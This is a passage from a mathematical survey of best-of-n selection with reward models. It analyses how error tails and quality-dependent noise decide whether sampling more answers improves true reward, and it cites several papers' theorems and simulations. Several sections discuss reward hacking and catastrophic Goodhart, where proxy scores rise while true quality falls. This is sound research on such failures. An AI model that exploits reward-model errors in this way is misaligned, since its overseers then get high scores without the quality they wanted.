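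Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more sample. For a smooth Q it is

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n·(1 − u)·Q′(u) du.

The factor u^n·(1 − u) is the probability that the new answer moves the winner's quantile from below u to above it. The best of the first n answers must lie below u, which has probability u^n, and the new answer must lie above it, which has probability 1 − u. The gain from the extra sample is then the difference in Q between the old winner and the new one. The factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the gain from the 101st sample depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 99th percentile.

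Since the factor is never negative, V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. But a small dip in the middle of Q may never show up in V(n), because the integral smooths it out. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has at most as many turning points as Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) either does the same or falls from the start. Increasing n shifts weight towards the falling part of Q, so once an additional sample stops helping, later ones won't help either.

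Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, in which the true reward has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative reward. That is too strong for best-of-n. Take Q(u) = u − u^10 + u^100, which stays between 0 and 1. The integral gives

V(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100).

This rises to 0.553 at n = 4, falls to 0.447 at n = 26, and then climbs towards 1. Stopping at the first peak would miss most of the possible gain. The stopping rule works only if Q has a single peak, as Gui and colleagues require.

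### Defects at the very top

Suppose two reward models have the same calibration curve except among the top fraction δ of scores. A set of n samples contributes to the difference in V(n) only if its winner comes from that top fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n. The difference is therefore at most this probability times the range of R, which is at most nδ times the range. A defect in the top 0.1% changes V(10) by at most 1% of the range, and it has its full effect only when n is well above 1,000.

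In one extreme case, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the sound reward model has Q(u) = u. The defective model is identical except that its top 0.1% of answers are worthless, with Q(u) = 0.

| n | V(n), sound model | V(n), defective model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.899 |
| 31 | 0.969 | 0.938 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.895 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The best n is only 31, even though the defect stays small in absolute terms until n approaches 1/δ = 1,000. An additional sample gains about 1/n² from the rising part of the curve and loses about δ to the defect, and these balance near n = √(1/δ). An almost invisible defect can therefore affect the choice of n when the remaining gains are also small.

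Gui and colleagues conclude that measuring true reward for n up to some limit cannot rule out V(n) returning to the average at larger n, because some calibration curve with that behavior fits any such measurements as closely as one likes. In their example, errors are normal except for a fraction η of answers, whose errors have a power-law tail. These exceptions change V(n) by at most nη times the range of R, which is 0.1% of the range when η is one in a million and n = 1,000. But for any η above zero, they change the limit of V(n) from the best possible reward to the average one.

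### Three outcomes for bounded rewards

When R is bounded, as correctness labels and most human ratings are, an extreme score must come mostly from an extreme error. The tail of the errors then determines whether a high reward makes such a score noticeably more likely.

Let p be the density of ε, and consider an answer with score s. If its reward is r, its error must be s − r. If its reward is r + 1, the error need only be s − r − 1. The ratio of the two likelihoods is p(s − r − 1)/p(s − r). Far out in the tail, this tends to e^λ, where λ is the limit of −(d/dt) log p(t), the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls. By Bayes' rule, the rewards of answers with extreme scores then follow the original distribution of R with each value r reweighted by e^(λr). Their average is

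E[R·e^(λR)]/E[e^(λR)].

Gui and colleagues prove that Q(u) converges to this number as u approaches 1, and V(n) converges to it as n grows. The theorem assumes that λ exists, that ε has a positive and reasonably smooth density, and that R comes arbitrarily close to its maximum with positive probability. There are three outcomes:

- If λ is infinite, as for normal errors, only the highest reward remains a credible explanation of an extreme score. V(n) approaches the best possible reward.
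- If λ is positive and finite, as for Laplace errors, high rewards get a fixed advantage. V(n) approaches a plateau above the average and below the maximum.
- If λ is zero, as for log-normal and Student's t errors, an extreme score says nothing about the reward. V(n) returns to the average, as if the reward model had picked at random.

The Laplace distribution has density exp(−|t|/b)/(2b), an exponential tail on each side, and λ = 1/b.

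The gap, by contrast, grows without limit in all of these cases. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error in the sample. It also cannot fall short of it by more than the range of R, or else the answer with the largest error would have won. So the gap follows the expected maximum of n errors to within a constant:

| Errors | λ | Limit of V(n) | Gap, leading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | infinite | best possible reward | σ·√(2 log n) |
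| Laplace, scale b | 1/b | plateau | b·log n |
| Standard log-normal | 0 | average reward | exp(√(2 log n)) |
| Student's t, ν > 1 degrees of freedom | 0 | average reward | proportional to n^(1/ν) |

How fast V(n) approaches these limits also depends on the error distribution. With normal errors and rewards spread continuously up to a maximum, the shortfall from the maximum shrinks like 1/√(log n), so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power. With Laplace errors, V(n) gets within any given distance of the plateau geometrically fast. With Student's t errors, the remaining advantage over a random answer eventually shrinks like n^(−1/ν), which is faster when the tails are heavier (smaller ν).

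True reward usually rises before it falls back to the average. The middle of a t-distribution resembles a normal distribution, in that the logarithm of its density falls more and more steeply out to √ν times its scale from the center. Beyond that it falls less steeply, so scores are informative only up to about this point. For pass/fail rewards with half of the answers correct, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the errors lowers the peak reward but hardly changes the n at which it occurs.

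Laplace and normal errors cannot produce a peak. Both have log-concave densities, which means the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Gui and colleagues show that Q never falls for such errors, whatever the distribution of R. Conversely, they prove that for any error density that is not log-concave and has a reasonably smooth logarithm, some two-valued reward makes Q fall somewhere.

### A pass/fail example

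The plateau is easy to calculate when R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose that 30% of answers are correct and the errors are Laplace with scale 1. Before scoring, the odds that an answer is correct are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. For a score above 1, the error is positive whether the answer is correct or not, and it is one unit smaller if the answer is correct. That multiplies the odds by e:

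0.43 × 2.72 = 1.16, a probability of 1.16/2.16, or about 0.54.

Every answer scoring above 1 has this same probability of being correct, so an answer scoring 50 is no more likely to be correct than one scoring 1.1. About 28% of answers score above 1, so Q is flat across the top 28%, and best-of-n needs few samples to reach the plateau. The best of 10 scores above 1 with probability 96%, and its chance of being correct is already within 0.02 of the plateau. The other 9,990 samples in a best-of-10,000 run would raise the score much further but add at most 0.02 to the chance of being correct.

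The height of the plateau depends on the scale of the errors. Halving the scale to 0.5 multiplies the odds by e² instead and raises the plateau to 76%, while doubling it to 2 lowers the plateau to 41%. A better reward model of this kind makes selection more useful, but more sampling cannot raise the plateau.

### Unbounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues had already proved similar results in 2024, without requiring R to be bounded. They study a slightly different procedure, which picks an answer at random from those that score at least t, and then let t rise. Their results carry over to best-of-n because, given the second-highest of n continuous scores, the winner is a random answer from those scoring higher. V(n) is therefore a weighted average of E[R | S ≥ t] over thresholds t, and the weight moves to higher thresholds as n grows. If E[R | S ≥ t] has a limit, finite or infinite, V(n) has the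 same one.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that R and ε are independent and that:

- R has a finite mean.
- ε is subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one large error usually accounts for the whole sum. Log-normal and Pareto distributions qualify.
- R has a sufficiently lighter tail than ε: for some p > 1, t^p·P(R > t)/P(ε > t) tends to zero.

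Therefore E[R | S ≥ t] tends to E[R] as t grows. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, because selecting for high scores ends up no better than not selecting at all.

The proof by Kwa and colleagues uses the fact that conditioning on S ≥ t reweights each reward r by P(ε > t − r). They choose a slowly growing cutoff h(t) and divide the possible rewards into four regions. Rewards below −h(t) are too rare to affect the result. Between −h(t) and h(t), the error tail is so flat that P(ε > t − r) barely depends on r, so conditioning leaves the distribution of R almost unchanged. Between h(t) and t − h(t), a high score requires both R and ε to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large error. Above t − h(t), the reward itself would have to be extreme, and the third assumption makes this negligible. Nearly all the conditional probability therefore lies between −h(t)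 and h(t), where the average reward is almost the same as it was before conditioning.

The third assumption matters because heavy-tailed errors ruin selection only when quality has a clearly lighter tail. If both tails are power laws, the assumption requires the exponent of R to exceed that of ε by more than 1. If P(R > t) instead falls like t^(−2.5) and P(ε > t) like t^(−2), most answers that score above t still do so because of error, but the few that do so because of quality are so good that the average true reward grows like √t. If quality and error have equally heavy tails, about half of the extreme scores come from high quality.

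Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. It assumes independence, a finite mean for R, no upper bound on R, and

P(ε > t + 1)/P(ε > t) → 0.

Then E[R | S ≥ t] grows without limit. The proof compares answers with R below some level c to answers with R above c + 1. An answer in the lower group needs an error of at least t − c to reach the threshold, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for any answer in the higher group. By assumption, errors of at least t − c become vanishingly rare relative to errors of at least t − c − 1 as t rises. The lower group's share of the selected answers therefore shrinks to zero, and the average reward eventually exceeds c, however large c is. The normal example at the start of this section is a special case.

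Exponential errors fall between the two theorems. With scale b, the ratio P(ε > t + 1)/P(ε > t) stays at e^(−1/b), between the 0 that Theorem 6 requires and the 1 that subexponential errors approach. V(n) again plateaus, and if R is normal with standard deviation σ_R, the limit is the mean of R after reweighting by e^(r/b), which is σ_R²/b above the original mean. With σ_R = b = 1, the highest-scoring answer is on average at most one standard deviation better than a random one, however many are sampled, even though the model sometimes produces answers four or five standard deviations better.

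### A Gumbel limit does not make selection safe

Normal, exponential and log-normal errors all have maxima with a Gumbel limit. If R is bounded, the scores have one too. Yet these three kinds of error lead to three different outcomes. The table shows Q(u) for pass/fail rewards with 30% of answers correct, where the normal errors have standard deviation 1, the Laplace errors have scale 1, and the log-normal errors are exponentials of standard normal variables:

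| Errors | Top 10% mark | Top 0.1% mark | One-in-a-million mark | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Laplace | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Log-normal | 45% | 34% | 31% | 30% |

The local length scale a(x) from the previous section explains why. The test for a Gumbel limit requires only that the derivative of a(x) tend to zero, but what happens to the true reward depends on a(x) itself, because 1/a(x), calculated for the errors, tends to λ. Normal, exponential and log-normal errors all pass the test, even though a(x) shrinks to zero for normal errors, is constant for exponential ones, and grows without limit for log-normal ones, slowly enough that its derivative still tends to zero.

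Errors with different types of limit can also lead to the same outcome, as Student's t errors (Fréchet) and log-normal errors (Gumbel) do.

The scale constant a_n is more informative than the limit law because it tracks a(x) as n grows. Suppose R is bounded and the errors are independent of it. If the spread of the winning score shrinks as n grows, this suggests that the winner's quality will keep improving. A constant spread suggests that quality will level off, and a growing spread suggests that it will eventually return to the average. These inferences hold only in units where S = R + ε, because exponentiating the scores would change their spread.

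When R is bounded and λ exists, light tails give a limit above the average here. Light tails alone do not guarantee continued improvement, since the exponential distribution is light-tailed by definition.

### A bound on the selected score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, bound the winning score for a range of tails. They assume that the proxy score satisfies

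P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some constants K and θ. Tails as light as the normal have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. (Their "sub-exponential" means that the tail is no heavier than exponential, which is nearly the opposite of "subexponential" in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.) Under this assumption, the expected score of the best of n answers exceeds that of a single answer by at most a constant times (log n)^(1/θ), for large n. The exponent is the best possible, because independent draws from a Weibull distribution, with upper tail exp(−t^θ), attain it.

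For θ = 2 this is √(log n), and for θ = 1/2 it is (log n)². The constants are loose. If the upper tail is exp(−√t), the expected maximum of 100 independent draws is 28.5, while the maximal inequality that Zhang and colleagues prove for θ < 1 gives an upper bound of 86.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n does not show severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour for scores of this kind. This is true of the score, which cannot explode, but the bound does not cover the true reward. An error distribution with tail exp(−√t) is subexponential, so Theorem 5 applies, and for a bounded R the true reward returns to the average. In the pass/fail example with 30% of answers correct, an answer that scores 28.5 under these errors has a 32% chance of being correct. At 97, roughly the expected maximum of 10,000 such errors, the chance is 31%.

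The assumption also excludes log-normal and power-law scores. Their tails are heavier than exp(−(t/K)^θ) for every positive θ, and their typical maxima grow faster than any power of log n.

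## How the gap grows when errors depend on quality

When normal errors are independent of quality, further sampling keeps improving the selected answer. This guarantee fails if the errors vary more for some answers than for others. Best-of-n can then converge on mediocre answers, or even the worst ones, although every error is normal and averages zero.

### A reward model that is right on average

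Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. The true reward R is standard normal. If R lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Otherwise the error is zero, so very good and very bad answers are scored exactly. This reward model is unbiased at every level of quality.

An answer can score 5 or more because it really is that good, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws, or because it is an ordinary answer with a large error, which happens about once in 190. The imbalance grows at higher scores, because a normal tail with standard deviation 2 falls much more slowly than one with standard deviation 1. So the selected answer's expected true reward cannot rise above 1 in the limit, even though the language model sometimes produces better answers. If the error had standard deviation 2 for all answers, the expected true reward at score s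 would be s/5, which has no upper limit.

The limiting true reward is 1. The footnote incorrectly gives it as 0, which is no better than a random answer. Between R = −1 and R = 1 the errors all have the same distribution, so better answers still need less error to reach a given score. By Bayes' rule, the density of R at score s is proportional to exp(−5R²/8 + sR/4) within this range, and it concentrates near R = 1 as s grows. This happens slowly, with an expected true reward of about 0.33 at a score of 5 and 0.56 at a score of 10.

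Changing which answers are noisy repairs the example. If the noisy answers are those with R between −2 and 0, the limit is 0 and selection gains nothing. If they are those between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, which is worse than choosing at random. Selection can therefore be unsafe even when errors average zero at every level of quality.

Kwa and colleagues conjecture that dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed scores, and light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause such a fall. They also mention the possibility that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they examined.

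### The widest spread wins

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded rewards. Suppose the error of an answer with true reward r is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(r), where σ(r) is continuous and largest at a single value r_σ. Suppose also that the language model produces answers with rewards arbitrarily close to r_σ. Then V(n), the expected true reward of the selected answer, converges to r_σ. If r_σ is below the average reward, best-of-n ends up worse than random choice.

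The reason is visible in the log-density of a score s for an answer with reward r. Apart from a constant, it is

−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s·r/σ(r)² − r²/(2σ(r)²) − log σ(r).

The spread σ affects the first term, which grows like s², while the reward enters only from the second term, which grows like s. If σ is the same for every answer, the first term cancels when answers are compared, and the second favours the highest reward, as in the independent case. If σ varies, the first term eventually outweighs the others as s grows. A bias that depends on quality would not change this, because it also enters at order s.

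For example, suppose half of the answers are good (R = 1, error standard deviation 1) and half are bad (R = 0, error standard deviation 1.5). The chance that an answer is good depends on its score as follows:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is good | 48% | 65% | 69% | 60% | 37% | 12% | 2% |

Higher scores are evidence of quality up to about 2, but above that they are evidence of large errors, which occur mostly in bad answers.

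The proof has three steps:

1. When a score is further from r than any of the standard deviations, a wider normal distribution always gives it a higher density. (The derivative of the log-density with respect to σ is −1/σ + (s − r)²/σ³, which is positive when |s − r| exceeds σ.)
2. Let σ_max be the largest standard deviation and pick a small η. Compare the answers whose standard deviation is below σ_max − η with those whose standard deviation is above σ_max − η/2. The first group's share of answers at score s, divided by the second group's, is at most exp(−cs² + O(s)) for some c > 0. This goes to zero however rare the second group is.
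3. Since σ is continuous and has a single maximum, only rewards close to r_σ have a standard deviation close to σ_max. The true rewards of extreme scorers therefore concentrate at r_σ.

The winning score grows like σ_max·√(2 log n), and because R is bounded, the gap grows at the same rate. A gap of this size also occurs with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ_max, where the true reward approaches its maximum. The growth of the gap is therefore not enough to determine whether the errors depend on quality.

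If several quality levels share the largest spread, their s² terms cancel, and the order-s term determines the selected level, which is the highest of them. The limit in the footnote example is therefore 1, the top of the noisy range.

Gui and colleagues also consider errors proportional to the reward, S = R(1 + ε), with ε normal. The spread of the errors is then proportional to |R|, which can help or harm best-of-n depending on the range of rewards. If rewards run from −2 to 1, the worst answers have the widest spread, and best-of-n converges to a reward of −2. If they run from 0 to 1, the best answers have the widest spread, and best-of-n converges to a reward of 1.

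If reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar answers, as Yang and colleagues expect, bad answers may well have the wider spread, which is the harmful direction. This is only a guess about any particular reward model and has to be checked against real scores.

A small difference in spread is enough to determine the limit, but the limit may be irrelevant in practice. If we reduce the bad answers' standard deviation in the example above from 1.5 to 1.1, the two groups' tails have equal height only at a score of 11. That is ten standard deviations above the good answers' mean, and reaching it would take more samples than anyone draws.

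### Correct and incorrect answers as competing maxima

When answers are simply correct or incorrect, we can see what decides the outcome without assuming normality. Gui and colleagues note that the odds of correctness at score s are the original odds multiplied by p_1(s)/p_0(s), where p_1 and p_0 are the densities of correct and incorrect answers' scores. As s grows, selection ends with correct answers if this ratio goes to infinity and with incorrect ones if it goes to zero. Differences in the type of tail matter most. If incorrect answers have an exponential tail and correct ones a normal tail, selection ends with incorrect answers in the limit, whatever the means and standard deviations. If both tails are of the same type, selection favors the group with the larger scale, and the means matter only if the scales are equal.

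Yano and colleagues describe the same comparison using maxima. Let p be the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Among n answers, let M_c be the highest score of a correct answer and M_w the highest score of an incorrect one. Best-of-n succeeds when M_c > M_w. Since R is 1 or 0, V(n) is the probability of success.

The analysis relies on two approximations. The first fixes the number of correct answers at np, rounded down, although the actual number varies from sample to sample by an amount of order √n. This is reasonable when np is large. But with p = 1% and n = 50, np rounds down to zero and the approximation predicts certain failure, even though 39% of samples of that size contain at least one correct answer.

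The second approximation replaces each maximum by its extreme-value limit:

M_c ≈ b_c + a_c·Z_c and M_w ≈ b_w + a_w·Z_w,

where Z_c and Z_w are independent draws from the limit laws, and the constants a and b are computed for np correct and n(1 − p) incorrect answers. The outcome depends on the lead of the typical correct maximum, measured in units of the incorrect maximum's scale:

β_n = (b_c − b_w)/a_w.

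Suppose a_c/a_w converges to a positive number. Then V(n) goes to 1 if β_n grows without limit, goes to 0 if β_n falls without limit, and approaches a value between 0 and 1 if β_n converges.

For normal scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the leading terms of β_n are

2(σ_c/σ_w − 1)·log n + ((μ_c − μ_w)/σ_w)·√(2 log n).

The standard deviations appear with log n and the means only with its square root, so for large n the larger standard deviation determines the outcome, in agreement with the variance theorem. If the standard deviations are equal, the larger mean determines it. If the means are also equal, the scores carry no information and V(n) stays at p.

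What happens at small n is a separate matter. Let q be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. With two samples, success requires two correct answers, or one of each and a correct ranking, so V(2) = p² + 2p(1 − p)q. It follows that

V(2) − V(1) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

The second sample helps exactly when q > 1/2. For normal scores, q = Φ((μ_c − μ_w)/√(σ_c² + σ_w²)), and the condition becomes μ_c > μ_w. Combining the first step with the limit gives the four patterns that Yano and colleagues describe:

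| Means | Standard deviations | Probability of a correct winner as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| μ_c > μ_w | σ_c > σ_w | rises towards 1 |
| μ_c < μ_w | σ_c > σ_w | falls at first, then rises towards 1 |
| μ_c > μ_w | σ_c < σ_w | rises at first, then falls towards 0 |
| μ_c < μ_w | σ_c < σ_w | falls towards 0 |

The third row is reward hacking, where μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. The reward model gives correct answers higher scores on average, but its scores for incorrect answers vary more.

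For normal scores, the starting direction and limit of V(n) determine what it does in between, though this is not true of curves in general. The logarithm of p_1(s)/p_0(s) is a quadratic function of s, so the calibration curve Q(u) changes direction at most once, and V(n) cannot change direction more often than Q(u).

Pairwise ranking accuracy on answers to the same prompt estimates q, which determines whether a second sample helps but not what happens at large n. With μ_c − μ_w = 1, σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.4, the reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 72% of the time, but the probability that the highest-scoring answer is correct still goes to zero as n grows.

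### The crossover n*

In the reward-hacking case, Yano and colleagues estimate where the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one. To leading order, the highest of n normal scores is μ + σ·√(2 log n). Setting the two maxima equal gives

μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n),

so √(2 log n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), and therefore

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, then n* = exp(3.125), or about 23. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3 instead, n* = exp(5.56), or about 260, and if they differ by 0.1, n* = exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. Because n* grows exponentially with the squared ratio, a modest error in estimating the standard deviations can change n* by a factor of ten.

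Yano and colleagues, who base an early-stopping rule on n*, say that it marks a crossover and not the exact optimum. The distinction is large in both examples. Numerical integration for σ_c = 1 and half of the answers correct gives:

| σ_w − σ_c | Best n | n* | n at which the typical best scores are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 | 23 | about 320 |
| 0.3 | about 15 | about 260 | about 4,700 |

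The best n is smaller than n* because sampling stops helping once higher scores become weaker evidence of correctness, which happens well before incorrect answers overtake correct ones. In the first example, with μ_c = 1 and μ_w = 0, the ratio p_1(s)/p_0(s) peaks at a score of 2.04, but the two tails are equal only at 3.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations above each group's mean.

The actual crossover comes later than n* because √(2 log n) overstates the typical maximum of n normal draws. This leading-order formula implies that one draw in 23 exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, but the true rate is one in 161. With half of the answers in each group, getting 161 from each takes about 320 samples.

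Stopping at n* instead of the best n lowers accuracy from 67% to 65% in the first example and from 71% to 64% in the second.

The formula also leaves out p. Yano and colleagues give a fuller equation that replaces n with n·p and n·(1 − p). They omit this correction from their stopping rule because it hardly changed accuracy in their tests, but it can change the meaning of n*. If only 10% of answers are correct in the first example, the chance that an answer is correct never exceeds 21% at any score. The top-scoring answer is then more likely to be incorrect than correct at every n, so there is no crossover, although V(n) still has a peak near n = 10.

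### How fast selection approaches certainty

Suppose r = σ_c/σ_w is greater than 1, so that a correct answer almost certainly has the highest score once n is large enough. The probability of failure falls roughly as a power of n, but the Gumbel approximation gives the wrong exponent.

The Gumbel approximation starts from β_n, the lead of the best correct score. It is about 2(r − 1)·log n, and the upper tail of a Gumbel variable falls like e^(−x). The best incorrect score therefore overcomes the lead with probability of about

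n^(−2(r−1)).

A direct calculation uses the normal tail. The best correct score is typically near σ_c·√(2 log n), which is r·√(2 log n) standard deviations out for an incorrect answer. A single incorrect answer gets that far with probability of about exp(−r²·log n) = n^(−r²). There are about n chances, so the probability of failure is about

n^(1−r²).

The exponents r² − 1 and 2(r − 1) differ by (r − 1)² because the Gumbel law drops the term −x²/(2b²) from the normal density. Here x is the distance above the one-in-n level b, in units of 1/b. An incorrect answer can win in this setting only if x is about (r − 1)·b². Since b² is about 2 log n, the dropped term is about −(r − 1)²·log n.

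The appendix by Yano and colleagues confirms the direct calculation and supplies the constant. They describe the best correct score by v, the expected number of correct answers that would exceed it. For large n, v follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. An incorrect answer's chance of beating that score is about v^(r²) times its chance of beating the one-in-np level. Averaging over v gives

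∫ v^(r²)·e^(−v) dv = Γ(1 + r²),

where Γ is the gamma function and v runs from 0 to infinity. The paper prints e^v in this integral, which would make it infinite, but its stated result is the one for e^(−v). The full formula also contains powers of log n and a factor that falls roughly like exp(−σ_c(μ_c − μ_w)·√(2 log n)/σ_w²). These corrections matter at practical sample sizes but do not change the exponent.

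The error of the Gumbel approximation grows quickly with n. With r = 2, equal means, and half of the answers correct, numerical integration at n = 1,000 gives a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000, while the Gumbel approximation with the usual constants gives 7 in 100,000. At n = 1,000,000 the values are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁰, so the approximation is too high by a factor of about 700. It still gives each typical maximum accurately.

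The same shortcut works when the limit law's tail matches that of the scores. For exponential scores whose scales have ratio r, both methods give a failure probability that scales as n^(1−r), because the exponential and Gumbel tails match. For Pareto scores whose upper tails fall like x^(−ρ_c) for correct answers and x^(−ρ_w) for incorrect ones, with ρ_c < ρ_w, both give n^(1−ρ_w/ρ_c). With ρ_c = 2 and ρ_w = 4, the failure probability falls like 1/n even though the scores are heavy-tailed, because correct answers have the heavier tail.

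If the standard deviations are equal (r = 1) and μ_c > μ_w, both exponents are zero. The probability of failure still goes to zero, roughly like exp(−(μ_c − μ_w)·√(2 log n)/σ), which is slower than any power of n. Gui and colleagues derive the same rate for independent normal errors.

A perfect checker does far better than any of these reward models. It fails only when none of the n answers is correct, which has probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) for small p. Extra samples can only lower this probability, whereas under a reward model each extra incorrect answer is another chance for a misleadingly high score. When half of the answers are correct, 20 samples bring the checker's probability of failure below one in a million, while the reward model with r = 2 and equal means needs nearly 4,000.

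## Simulations: what happens at practical sample sizes

The limit theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity, but best-of-n always uses a finite n. Simulations can test how accurate the theory is at sizes such as n = 32 or n = 512. The researcher chooses distributions for the true reward R and the error ε, draws n pairs, selects the pair with the highest sum and records its true reward, then repeats this many times. Because the researcher chooses the error distribution, the results can't show which distribution a real reward model has.

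### The Gumbel approximation at n = 32

For normal scores, Yano and colleagues report that the extreme-value approximation deviates by about 3 to 4% on average when n = 32, so their early-stopping rule never stops before 32 samples. They do not specify which quantity deviates, but the figure would fit the expected maximum. For 32 standard normal scores, the usual constants give an expected maximum of 2.14, which is 3% above the true value of 2.07. The wider scale printed in the paper gives 2.22, which is 7% too high.

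A small error in the mean does not carry over to the tail. For the same 32 scores and the usual constants, direct calculation gives:

| Level | True chance that the best of 32 exceeds it | Gumbel approximation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 55% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.2% | 5.6% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.41% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0009% | 0.030% | 32 |

The approximation is therefore good enough for predicting a typical winning score, but not for estimating how often an extreme one turns up.

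Yano and colleagues also prove that the error in the predicted probability of selecting a correct answer is at most the largest error in the distribution function of the best correct score plus the largest error in that of the best incorrect score. With 100 answers in each group and the usual constants, each of these errors is about 0.06, so the predicted accuracy is off by at most about 12 percentage points. A bound of this size is useful when accuracy is around 60%, but it is too loose to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

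In simulations with normal scores, Yano and colleagues find that accuracy follows their Gumbel scaling formula, although the formula has the wrong exponent. The error is hard to see on a plot of accuracy. In the previous section's example with r = 2, the true and approximate failure probabilities at n = 1,000 were 3 and 7 in 100,000, so both accuracies would appear as 100%.

The tilted policy that Faria and Smith use as a stand-in for best-of-n has a different weakness, which is that its scores vary too much. For standard normal scores and n = 32, its scores have a mean of 1.92 and a standard deviation of 1. The true best-of-32 scores have a similar mean, 2.07, but a standard deviation of only about 0.5. The tilted policy returns an answer scoring below 1 about 18% of the time, compared with 0.4% for best-of-32.

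### Ten combinations of reward and error

Kwa and colleagues simulated selection for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials per setting. True rewards followed either a normal distribution or a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. Errors were independent of the true rewards and had a standard deviation of 1, except for Lévy errors, which have infinite variance. This setup favours the reward model because most of the variation in ordinary scores comes from the true reward.

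| Errors | Normal rewards | Student's t rewards (10 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | rises throughout | rises throughout |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | rises, then declines from n of about 100 or 1,000 | same |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | same | peak reported near n = 100,000 |
| Log-normal | same | same |
| Lévy | never clearly above average | never clearly above average |

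With Lévy errors, selecting the highest-scoring answer fails even at small sample sizes, because the errors' upper tail falls only like 1/√x. A standard Lévy variable exceeds 63 in about one draw in ten, so even among ten answers the error usually outweighs any difference in quality.

The evidence for a late peak is weaker for Student's t errors with 5 degrees of freedom. Kwa and colleagues report a peak around n = 100,000 and a decline afterwards, but the largest n they tested was 65,536. The location is plausible because the reward and error tail probabilities become equal only at a level that each exceeds about once in 360,000 draws, so errors start to dominate only at large n. Confirming the decline would require larger n and more trials. Once selection no longer favors high reward, the winner's reward has a standard deviation of about 2, so an average over 100 trials has a standard error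 of 0.2.

With log-normal errors and Student's t rewards, the selected reward declines in simulation but grows without bound in the limit. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline as consistent with their theorem on heavy-tailed errors, but that theorem requires rewards to have a lighter tail than errors. Here the rewards have a power-law tail, which is eventually heavier than any log-normal tail, so in the limit extreme scores come from extreme rewards. The simulated decline is still the relevant result for anyone choosing n, because the reward's tail overtakes the error's only beyond about n = 10^60 if the error is a rescaled exponential of a standard normal variable.

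### Bounded rewards and 162 settings

Gui and colleagues ran a much larger study of 162 settings, combining three reward distributions, nine kinds of error and six correlations (0.5 to 0.95) between score and true reward. For each setting, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 answers and estimated the selected reward at 18 values of n up to 512.

In the 54 primary settings, rewards are uniform between −√3 and √3, so they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors then have a standard deviation of 1.73 when the correlation is 0.5, and 0.33 when it is 0.95.

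The highest of 18 noisy averages tends to be too high, for the same reason that the highest of 18 reward-model scores does. Gui and colleagues therefore count a downturn only if the fall from the apparent peak to n = 512 has a 95% confidence interval above zero, after an adjustment for having picked the peak from the data. By this standard, 24 primary settings turn down, 20 rise to their highest value at n = 512, and 10 are plateaus or boundary cases:

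| Errors | Settings | Result up to n = 512 | Limit as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | all rise | best possible reward |
| Laplace | 6 | five inconclusive plateaus, one highest at 512 | plateau |
| Student's t, 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | 24 | all turn down | average |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 | some rise, some inconclusive | average |
| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | 6 | all rise | average |
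| Proportional to the reward | 6 | all rise | best possible reward |

Several of the Laplace settings have an apparent peak before 512, although theory rules out a true peak for Laplace errors. These apparent peaks are random fluctuations along a flat stretch, which is why the strict standard matters.

A higher correlation delays the downturn and makes it smaller but doesn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moves from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95, and the drop by n = 512 shrinks from 0.495 to 0.296. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak is at n = 128 and the drop is only 0.018, which is too small for a simulation with 100 trials to detect.

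Changing the reward distribution changes the counts:

| Rewards | Downturn | Plateau or boundary | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 10 | 20 |
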